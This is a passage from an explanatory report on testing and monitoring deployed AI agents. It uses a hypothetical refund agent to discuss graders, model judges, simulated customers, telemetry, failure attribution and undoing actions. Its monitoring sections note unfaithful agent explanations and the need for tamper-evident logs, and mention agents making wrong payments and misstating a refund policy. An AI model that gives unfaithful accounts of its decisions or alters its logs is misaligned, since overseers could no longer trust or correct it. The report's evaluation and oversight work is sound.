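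Program graders can also be too lenient. *Veritas* altered reference solutions for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and ran the official tests on them. Of the 133 altered solutions, 44 passed. Fifteen of those had the same effect as the original and 29 had a different effect, though a different effect isn't always wrong. *Veritas* also applied two checks that any team could copy: the reference solution has to pass, and doing nothing has to fail.

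The performance of model judges depends heavily on what they are shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs at a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. For four types of fault, the agent's final reply stayed the same. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, but it flagged the correct versions equally often, so it did no better than guessing. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. The faults were artificial and the desk was simple, so real agents will be harder to judge, but comparing faulty runs with matched correct ones is a good way to test any judge.

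Model judges appear to do worse on live traffic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation, and its model judge caught only about a fifth of the defects that human reviewers did. Other judges have done much better with detailed instructions for each task. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge notes on what each task required and took a majority vote over several runs. The judge's agreement with people was 0.84 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *ClawTrack* (2026) used scoring guides for each task and reached 0.85, close to the 0.87 among its three human experts, though on only 50 turns.

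Human labels aren't perfect either. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of phone agents and agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, before discussing their disagreements. Results also depend on the choice of judge. On the same 128 runs in *iOSWorld* (2026), one judge passed 79 criteria that people had failed, and another passed 188 such criteria.

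A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. *Catching One in Five* recommends a formula from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the shop's judge catches 20% of wrong refunds and flags 1% of correct ones. If it flags 2% of runs, the true failure rate is (2 − 1) / (20 − 1), or about 5.3%. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically why they may not. A judge can make more mistakes on some kinds of run than others, so error rates measured on the old agent don't necessarily apply to the new one. The paper recommends that people check a random sample of runs from each agent. It includes no tests of its method with live judges, but the advice is easy to follow for a shop that changes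 its prompt every week.

### Simulated customers are too easy

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

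The simulated customers were polite and told the agent everything at once. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49% of its turns and brief in 1%, while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%. A simulated customer may open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, so the agent doesn't have to work out who the customer is. A person may write only that they need help with a return "under Sarah". More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also tested, on 50 tasks, a prompt based on their findings, but it made the simulation less realistic overall.

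*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult shop tasks and understated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The refund agent's release manifest should therefore include the simulated customer, because an update to it could easily hide a real fall in quality or make quality appear to fall when it hasn't.

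Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the agent had succeeded. These participants said yes for 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench's program failed, and rated a third of the runs it passed as failures or only partial successes. Grader error doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because the participants were playing a role and couldn't see the database, the tasks included the faulty ones, and a customer can be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. But the pass rate is still a poor guide to how customers feel.

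Zhou and colleagues suggest running the whole suite with simulated customers and then repeating a smaller, varied part of it with people. The refund shop could use its own staff for the tests with people, provided they hadn't written the policy.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has reliable tests. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k runs succeed. Pass^k is more useful for the refund agent, because a shop can't make eight payments and keep only the correct one.

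Both are averages over tasks, and they show differences that the ordinary success rate hides. Here are two agents that each succeed 90% of the time:

| Measure | Every task succeeds 90% of the time | Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The first agent's pass^8 is 0.9⁸. The last row averages Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, (2p − 1)², over all tasks. The first agent's average is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. The second agent scores 1 on every task, including the one it always fails.

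If all types of request are equally common, both agents make 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 requests. The shop can prevent the second agent's mistakes today by sending the failing type of request to staff. It can't do this with the first agent, because its mistakes could occur in any type of request.

To estimate pass^k, a team runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. If seven of eight runs succeed, the estimate of pass^4 is 35/70, or 50%. Raising 7/8 to the fourth power would give 59%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average.

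In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly took this as a sign of inconsistency. The agent must also have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, because a 61% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of only 2%. The 61% average doesn't show this variation.

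The consistency score tends to be too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the first agent in the table would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The score is still useful for comparing agents with the same number of runs, but a five-run score isn't comparable with a twenty-run score.

### Reliability beyond the success rate

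Rabanser and colleagues tested whether better models are also more reliable. They ran 15 models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, which involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and on the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known errors. They divided reliability into four dimensions borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
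| Consistency | Run every task five times and compare outcomes, actions and costs | Outcomes varied in every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
| Robustness | Reword the request, change data formats, or make tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording hurt some of them badly |
| Predictability | Ask the agent after each task how confident it is | Newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate, but they often couldn't tell which tasks they had failed |
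| Safety | Have GPT-4o look for broken rules in the traces | Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity |

Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

The rewording result matters most for the refund agent. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real people write. Some agents did much worse on these versions, even though the meaning stayed the same. A test suite whose customers all write in clean, complete sentences would miss this. A simple remedy is to store several wordings of each request.

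The result on tool faults is less reassuring than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, through timeouts, server errors and similar faults. But in their published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). To learn how its agent behaves when the payment system is down, a shop should let every fault reach the agent.

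The agents' confidence isn't much use for deciding which refunds a person should check. On the Princeton page, the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it got right than one it got wrong ranged from 0.42 to 0.75 across the 13 agents. Random confidence would give 0.5, and five agents scored lower.

The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a single airline task changes the score by almost four percentage points. The safety results depend on a model judge. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

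Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability needs separate attention because current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but consider this irrelevant in practice. For consistency, the objection that better models will become reliable anyway is stronger than they allow. If average success is a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 83%, the accuracy of the best agent on the Princeton page, it could be as low as 0.44, so there was plenty to measure. At 99% it is at least 0.96, so measuring consistency separately will add little as models approach that level on a suite. Measuring robustness and safety will still be useful, because an agent that succeeds on 99% of neatly worded requests may fail on badly worded ones, and the remaining 1% could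 include a very large payment.

### How many cases a suite needs

Suppose the old refund agent passes 90% of cases and the team wants to notice if a new version falls to 87%. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as in the canary example, and separate cases for each version, it needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

Detecting a three-point fall takes 1,770 independent cases per version, far more than τ-bench's 165. A suite of 100 cases can detect a very large fall, but it can't detect one of three points.

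Running both versions of an agent on the same cases and comparing the results with McNemar's test can reduce the number of cases needed to detect a fall in the success rate. If the new version breaks 4.5% of cases and fixes 1.5%, a net fall of three points, about 520 cases are enough. If it breaks 6.5% and fixes 3.5%, detecting the same net fall takes about 870.

How much pairing helps depends on how consistent the agent is. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will give different results on 18% of cases when a team runs the same version twice. These random differences hide the real differences between versions, so pairing helps very little. Repeated runs help more for this agent, and 354 cases with five runs each are as good as 1,770 cases with one. If an agent always passes or always fails a given case, pairing works very well and repeated runs add nothing. A team can check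 how consistent its agent is by running the current version twice before testing a new one.

The cases also need to be independent, and often they aren't. The 201 tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* come from 47 templates, with four or five variants of each, and the paper uses the template as the unit in its statistics. If variants of one template have a correlation of 0.5, the 201 tasks provide only about as much information as 76 independent ones. Fifty versions of the broken kettle case with different names and prices would make the refund suite bigger but not much more informative.

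Rare violations are even harder to rule out by testing. If the agent never pays the wrong person in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, this shop would send 100 payments a day to the wrong people. In general, n clean runs rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 runs, and a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million, which nobody will run. For errors that the shop can't accept at all, a payment tool that blocks payments to unverified customers is better protection than any number of clean test runs.

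### Keeping a suite current with production failures

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has published one of the more detailed accounts of how a company maintains a large test suite. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes the tests for Bits Investigation, an agent that looks for the causes of outages. The team built the platform after improvements for one kind of outage had made other investigations worse without anyone noticing. Testing each tool separately hadn't helped, because the agent often got valid results from several tools and combined them wrongly.

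Each test case contains the real cause of a past outage and a snapshot of the signals available at the time. The agent sees only the snapshot. Engineers first wrote the cases by hand. Then the team began turning customers' feedback on investigations into cases, which let them add cases about ten times as fast. The agent now drafts the explanation of the cause using the customer's feedback, and people review drafts with low confidence scores. Barton reports that this cut the time to validate a case by more than 95% in a week.

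Datadog's early snapshots held only the signals connected with the cause, so the agent had little to search through and scored better than in real investigations. The team added unrelated services and background errors, and had to discard many old cases because the original data had expired. The pass rate fell by about 11% and the number of cases by 35%. Datadog now runs tens of thousands of scenarios a week. One full run revealed a regression caused by a new reasoning strategy that had looked excellent on a small subset of scenarios.

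Barton says the rebuilt suite predicts how the agent behaves in production, but gives no figures. If the agent misunderstands a type of outage, it may write the same misunderstanding into the answer key. Barton mentions studies that compared the agent's drafts with human judgements, but doesn't report the results. Customers who give feedback may also differ from those who don't, so failures that draw no feedback are probably still underrepresented.

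The refund shop could follow the same steps on a smaller scale. After the delivery-charge incident, staff would save a few of the 300 orders with the policy that applied that day, replace the customers' personal details, and keep the other orders on each account. They would write the correct refund for each themselves, since the agent got it wrong. They would have to do this before the shop deletes its traces.

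### Whether a suite predicts live results

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), which followed a customer-service agent through versions 0 to 10. Versions that failed fewer offline tests received higher satisfaction scores from customers. But eleven versions is a small sample, and both measures could have gotten better because the team was improving everything at once. The team also used the tests to discard weak versions, so customers never rated those.

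*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared many offline measures with the results of live experiments on code suggestions. None of the relationships it reports was statistically significant after a correction for testing so many pairs. Some were in the expected direction. For example, users also tended to dismiss suggestions that did badly in a simulated trial. There were so few live experiments that the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship. Still, if GitHub's developers can't yet rank versions offline with confidence, even with an enormous number of users, a small team should not be too confident in its own offline tests.

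*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) helps explain how a careful test suite can fail to predict live results. The paper concerns chat assistants, but its three conditions fit the refund agent well. The grader has to measure what the shop cares about, including whether the customer gets a correct explanation, which a correct database doesn't guarantee. It also has to detect the differences between versions, including kinds of behaviour its designers never saw. The suite needs a mix of cases that preserves those differences, so it must include damaged items with delivery charges.

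The shop can check its test suite by recording, for each release, the change in failures that the suite predicted and the change measured in the canary release. With weekly releases, it would have about 50 pairs after a year, enough to show whether the suite is any good at predicting which versions will do worse.

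## What telemetry records and how well it reveals failures

Once the refund agent is live, the shop's evidence about it comes from telemetry, mostly traces. A trace is a set of spans. Each span records one timed operation, such as a model call or a payment, and identifies the span that started it.

### One refund, span by span

Suppose the faulty prompt from the midnight release is live when a customer like the one in the broken-kettle test case asks for "everything back". The kettle cost $40 and delivery cost $6.

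| Span | Starts | Lasts | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request (the whole run) | 0.0 s | 8.6 s | Customer's message, account, release manifest | OK |
| Model call | 0.1 s | 2.0 s | In: prompt and message. Out: a call to look up the order | OK |
| Order lookup | 2.1 s | 0.2 s | Kettle $40, delivery $6, reported damaged | OK |
| Model call | 2.3 s | 2.6 s | In: the same text plus the order. Out: a call to pay $46 | OK |
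| Policy check | 4.9 s | 0.1 s | Identity verified, $46 is below the $100 cap, payment allowed | OK |
| Payment | 5.0 s | 1.1 s | $46 to the original card, provider's payment reference | OK |
| Model call | 6.1 s | 2.4 s | Out: the text of the reply | OK |
| Reply | 8.5 s | 0.1 s | Message sent to the customer | OK |

Every span has the status OK. The mistake is in the second model call, where the agent asked to pay $46 instead of $40. The policy check, an ordinary program, tests only identity and the cap, so it let the payment through. An ordinary program often throws an exception at the point of failure, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, while an agent can make a bad decision early and carry on for many steps before anyone sees the result.

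An engineer who opens this trace a month later needs more than the list of steps:

| Field | What staff can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Manifest version | Which prompt, model and tools produced the payment |
| Full input to each model call | Whether the model saw the words "in full", and what order data it had |
| Raw tool arguments and results | Whether the lookup was wrong or the decision was |
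| Identities | Which customer the agent served and whose credentials it used |
| Permission used, with its limit | Whether the cap allowed the payment or something bypassed it |
| Approval: who, when, and what they saw | Whether a manager approved $40 or $46 |
| Outside state before and after | Whether the money actually moved |

Teams most easily forget to record the state of outside systems. The payment span shows the provider's reply at the time, but the bank may reject the transfer a day later. *Agent System Operations* (2026) suggests adding checkpoints to traces, such as the repository revision a coding agent was working on. For the shop, the checkpoints would be copies of the order and its payments before and after the run. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also recommends tamper-evident traces, which matter if the agent can write to where its logs are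 stored.

Many simple logs keep only outputs, but there is good evidence for recording inputs too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step where each run failed. A debugging agent then found that step in 30% of cases with the complete trace, 23% without the system's configuration, 19% without the inputs to each step, and 17% without either.

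### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for producing and exporting traces, metrics and logs. Its conventions for generative AI supply common names so that a monitoring tool can read traces from different agents. Each agent invocation, model call and tool call is recorded as a span, and token use and duration are recorded as metrics. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, developers should name a model-call span after the operation and the model, such as "chat" followed by the model's name.

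The conventions aren't finished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. The names also keep changing. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for telemetry, reports that version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's provider, 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, and 1.41 changed how tool spans are named and split agent invocations into two kinds. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing software keeps using the format of version 1.36 or earlier unless a team opts in to the newest one. A team that opts in without updating its dashboards may see the cost chart drop to zero while the agent runs normally, so it would be sensible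 to list the convention version in the release manifest.

Even with a common format, the data may be incomplete. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes agent frameworks that read a provider's token counts but never pass them on, which leaves gaps in the cost figures. Work that passes between agents is even harder to follow. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow one request. The refund shop would have the same problem with a separate fraud-checking agent, unless each agent passed the trace's identifier to the next.

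Standard telemetry fields can show that a run failed without showing where the fault began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests this on generated workflows in which an agent pipeline updates one record. Zhu and Pu planted a reference to the wrong record at an early step. Every later step then works, the update succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. Five models read several versions of the traces. When a trace kept only the fields that map directly to OpenTelemetry's generic conventions, the models could nearly always tell that a run had failed, but they identified the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. With the full trace, they identified it 34% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the pipeline's decisions, none of the models identified the step in any run.

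This test is stricter than necessary, because the generative AI conventions also define events for a model's inputs and outputs, and a team that records those events keeps much of the information the models lacked. The near-perfect detection is also misleading, because it depends on a final check against a known right answer, and the refund agent's trace has no such check.

### How 300 wrong refunds can look normal

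A team can calculate many signals from its traces. Here are invented but plausible figures for the shop on a normal day and on the day of the delivery-charge fault:

| Signal | Normal day | Day of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an error | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Median time per run | 8.6 s | 8.6 s |
| Model cost per run | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Order lookups per refund | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total refunded | $200,000 | $201,800 |
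| Complaints about refunds | 60 | 50 |
| Delivery charges refunded | 24 | 324 |
| Payments that differ from the amount due | 5 | 305 |

The agent does the same work at the same speed but requests slightly larger refunds, so errors, delays and running costs don't change. Total refunds rise by 0.9%, well within ordinary variation. Complaints fall because customers who are refunded too much are satisfied. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) says more generally that a decline in an agent's quality may not appear in infrastructure metrics at all, so people find it only by reading logs one at a time.

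Errors and costs are still worth watching because they reveal other faults. A Red Hat blog post describes an agent that opened 43 duplicate tickets overnight. The first call had succeeded, but its response timed out, so the agent kept retrying. An alarm on repeated identical calls would have stopped this after the third call. The same agent charged $4,000 to the wrong account, and Red Hat says cost tracking would have shown the unusual spending. That seems doubtful, since a charge of normal size to the wrong account leaves the total unchanged. Red Hat sells the monitoring platform it recommends, and it doesn't say which company had the incident or when.

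The mix of actions is a better guide to changes in behaviour. Suppose the refund agent normally pays 40% of requests, declines 45% and hands 15% to staff, and after a model update the figures are 46%, 46% and 8%. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is (6 + 1 + 7) / 2 = 7 percentage points, so at least 7% of requests must now end differently. With 10,000 requests a day, chance alone moves the share of payments by up to about 1.4 points between two days, so a shift of 6 points is too large to be chance. The agent may still not be the cause, because the mix of requests also changes with the season. The shop should therefore compare similar weeks and look at each type of request separately. These comparisons would not catch the delivery-charge fault, which changes the amount of a payment but not the action.

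*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested whether statistical detectors could identify failed runs from the shape of their traces, using features such as the length of a run, the number of events and the dependencies between steps. On 376 coding runs, the better detectors reached an AUC of about 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, partly because failed runs tended to be shorter. On 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, no detector reached 0.70, even after the run had finished.

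The shop therefore has to check the content, for example by grading a sample. If 3% of the day's 10,000 runs are wrong and staff read 100 runs, they have a 5% chance of seeing no wrong refund. A model judge that catches a fifth of defects, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, would have a 55% chance of finding none in a sample of that size.

Another way to catch the fault is the hourly alarm on refunded delivery charges, though it works only if someone has thought to count them. The shop normally refunds about one an hour. If the counts vary at random, an alarm set at six in one hour would go off by mistake about once every 70 days. The fault raises the average to more than 13 an hour, so the alarm would almost certainly go off within an hour or so.

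Comparing payments with the business ledger requires less foresight. A separate program takes each payment from the provider's records, works out from the order what the customer was due, and lists the differences. It also finds duplicate payments and those missing from every trace. It can't detect whether the kettle was broken. It will also miss an error if it applies the same mistaken rule as the agent, so different people should write the program and the agent.

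### Can a model find the faulty step?

Somebody then has to explain why a payment was wrong. In 2025 researchers began testing whether a language model could find the reason by reading the trace.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. GPT-4o named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Reading the log step by step worked better for finding the exact step, but average accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

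*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets models the harder task of finding and classifying all 841 errors in 148 traces, which are in an OpenTelemetry format. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18% of errors in research tasks and 5% in coding tasks. The average coding trace was over 600,000 tokens long, more than several of the models could process. The researchers work at Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools. Many of the errors in the traces are minor formatting mistakes, so a low score doesn't mean that a model misses the errors that matter.

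Newer models are clearly better. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Who&When test on its short logs in 2026, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested both short and long ones:

| Test | Models | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 19% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | GPT-4o | 15–26% | 7–9% |
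| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 45% | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | 45–50% | not tested |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The short logs have at most ten steps, and the long ones average 29. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a sample of only 63 short and 28 long logs, which is too small to rank the models. In *DeFA* (2026), three recent Chinese models that read the logs step by step did worse, finding the exact step in 22% to 27% of all 184 cases. They came within three steps in about 60% of cases, but that is a wide margin because most logs have ten steps or fewer.

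Scores are much higher on some newer benchmarks. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by planting one error in a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because accuracy on them was already close to the maximum. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that high scores on Who&When Pro may have little to do with debugging. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-counting classifier that looks at one step at a time found 95% to 100% of the planted errors. It can't compare a step with earlier ones, so it must be recognising the wording of planted errors. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning always stops just after the error. Small models trained on that system scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. Without such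 training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56% to 59%, and the two that were also tested with the added reasoning lost at most 9 points.

Detection rates can differ between planted and natural errors. On another benchmark, the word-counting classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. A team buying a debugging tool should ask for its score on natural failures.

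Zheng and colleagues also suggest that models' internal activations contain information about failures that is missing from their output. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short logs, while the model itself identified it in 11% to 14%. The gap may reflect information missing from the model's output, but the classifier was trained on labelled failures and could have learned surface patterns like those Xu and Gao found. Teams that use a model through a provider's API can't read its activations.

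The refund agent's runs probably resemble the longer logs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 400 failed customer-service runs from τ²-bench, which averaged 29 steps. The critical error often came in the middle or later, and in 61% of cases it was in the agent's reasoning, typically because the agent had misread information it already had. In logs this long, the best models find the right step perhaps a third of the time. Their suggestions could still save work if engineers check them rather than simply accept them. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. Checking a model's suggestion takes much less time. In Zhu and Pu's experiment, two of the five models always named a culprit, even when the trace fitted two equally well and the prompt told the models to abstain.

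Which step counts as faulty also depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues would blame the model call that asked for $46. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake, so they would blame a policy check that was supposed to cover delivery charges. Under either definition, the shop still wouldn't learn that a developer added "in full" to the prompt. Staff can find that out without accurately attributing single runs, by grouping the 300 wrong refunds by manifest and noticing that all of them came from the new one. Zhang and colleagues found something similar: their methods were usually wrong about individual failures, but all of the methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall.

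### What telemetry from deployed agents shows

Benchmarks give little information about how people use agents at work. Model providers can see more of this. Anthropic studied its own traffic in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and could follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

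Anthropic could see only individual tool calls from other companies' agents. A Claude model rated each call for risk and autonomy and judged whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. About 80% of calls seemed to have some safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering.

A model made these judgements from whatever text accompanied the call, so they can't account for a payment cap in the customer's own software or a manager who approves everything without looking. Irreversible actions are a small share of calls but could still cause much of the harm, since 0.8% of a million calls is 8,000. Longer turns could mean that users trust the agent more, give it harder work or have a newer model, and Anthropic's data can't fully separate these. The study covers one provider's customers, and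 early 2026 is several model generations ago. Most importantly, it measures what agents do and how closely people watch them, not whether the actions were correct, which only the customers' own ledgers could show.

### Private data, lost traces and unreliable explanations

Complete traces contain whatever customers write, which may include addresses, card numbers or medical reasons for a return. The same text is often stored more than once. In the kettle run, the harness sends the conversation to the model at every call, so the customer's message appears in the request span and in three model inputs, and a deletion request must cover all four copies.

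Automatic redaction helps but is imperfect. Zhao and colleagues removed the free-text task descriptions from their 1,187 public agent configurations because some contained contact details. A scan for seven patterns, such as email addresses and phone numbers, then found nothing. They warn that such a scan can't guarantee that no identifying details remain, and the old text is still in the project's public version history.

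Redacting everything would protect customers but make the traces useless, since Zhu and Pu's models detected nothing without the content of decisions. A reasonable compromise is to replace names and addresses with codes that only a few people can match to customers, and to keep amounts, order details and the agent's decisions.

Deciding how long to keep traces involves a similar compromise. Red Hat's agent told a customer that the refund period was 90 days when it was 30, and the customer returned a $280 product on day 47. A company that deleted traces after 30 days would by then have had no record of what the agent promised. The refund shop could delete full conversations after a few months and keep a short payment record for as long as its accounts require.

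Sampling can lose the evidence too. If the shop keeps 1% of traces at random, it will have traces for only about three of the 300 wrong refunds and will lack the records it needs to correct the rest. Many teams keep every trace that contains an error and sample the others, but wrong refunds have no error status. Sampling is even more likely to miss rare faults. If 10 of the day's 10,000 runs are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them on about nine days out of ten. The shop has little reason to discard traces to save space, since even at 100 kilobytes a run, 10,000 runs take up only 1 gigabyte a day. Agents that run for hours produce far more data, so their operators should keep a short record of every action that changes an outside system and sample only the bulky text.

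A trace may also contain the model's explanation of its decision, but that explanation may not give the real cause. In the kettle run, the agent might write that it is refunding $46 "because the policy covers damaged orders". This suggests that the agent misread the policy, when the real cause is a sentence in the prompt. Qi and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can make people trust an agent too much. Model judges also depend on explanations. The accuracy of the three models in Xu and Gao's study fell by 42 to 46 points when the reasoning text was missing. Plausible but wrong reasoning would probably mislead them.

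Testing a suspected cause is safer. Staff can replay the kettle request 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent pays $46 in most of the first group and $40 in most of the second, the sentence matters, whatever the agent wrote. Chen and colleagues' debugging agent found the right step in 33% of cases when it could rerun parts of a failed run, and in 30% when it could not.

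### Should the system that records also intervene?

By the time anyone reads the trace of a wrong refund, the money has been paid out. Cruz (2026) argues in *AI Runtime Infrastructure* that recording isn't enough, because logging a failure explains it but doesn't restore correctness. Cruz proposes a layer between the model and the application that monitors a run and can block an action, trigger a recovery or change what the model remembers. The paper offers no measurements, and its main example, which manages an agent's memory, wouldn't have stopped any wrong refunds.

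How well this works depends on how the layer decides which runs to stop. Suppose a statistical monitor catches 60% of wrong runs and also stops 10% of correct ones. With 300 wrong runs in 10,000, it would stop 180 wrong runs and 970 correct ones. More than five customers with a good claim would wait for each mistake it prevented. The results for the τ-bench detectors in *CatchBench* give no reason to expect much better. A second monitor might help, because different methods miss different faults. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a model judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which bad data had corrupted its context. A statistical monitor showed the opposite pattern, and collecting its data took less than a millisecond in a typical step.

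A fixed rule is far more precise. The ledger program that works out what each customer is due could run before the payment instead of after it. It would have stopped all 300 wrong refunds, and it would raise false alarms only when the rule or the order data was wrong. The case for letting it block payments is very strong, because the rule is easy to test and a mistaken block makes the customer wait briefly for a member of staff.

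An intervening layer can also fail, and the shop must then choose between paying without the check and paying nobody. A layer that shortens the agent's memory or rewrites its input changes the agent the team tested, so it belongs in the release manifest and the evaluation suite. The trace must also record each intervention. Otherwise, an engineer who replays the run will give the model a different input and may never reproduce the fault.

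## What experiments show about undoing an agent's actions

A check that runs before a payment can stop a wrong refund, but some mistakes will get past every check, and the shop then has to repair what the agent did. Many agent frameworks have a rewind function, but it usually restores the agent's own state and not the shop's records or the customer's bank account.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's state from the state of the world. The agent's state is its conversation, notes and place in the task. The harness can always restore this to an earlier point because it is only data. The state of the world includes everything the agent has changed outside itself, and the harness can restore only some of that. If the shop rewinds the refund agent to the moment before it paid $46 for the broken kettle, the agent loses its record of the payment, but the customer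 still has the $46.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's own state, and a snapshot is a copy of outside data, such as a file or a database table, saved before the agent changed it. When neither can undo an action, the shop needs a compensating action, such as refunding a charge.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model can't eliminate the difficulty of undoing actions, because better planning can't unsend an email. They present this as a proved result, although it follows almost directly from how they define irreversible actions. They still seem right to conclude that a team that wants agents whose mistakes are easier to repair has to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel each booking, or reorder the work so that irreversible steps come last.

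### Sagas, and an exchange that fails halfway

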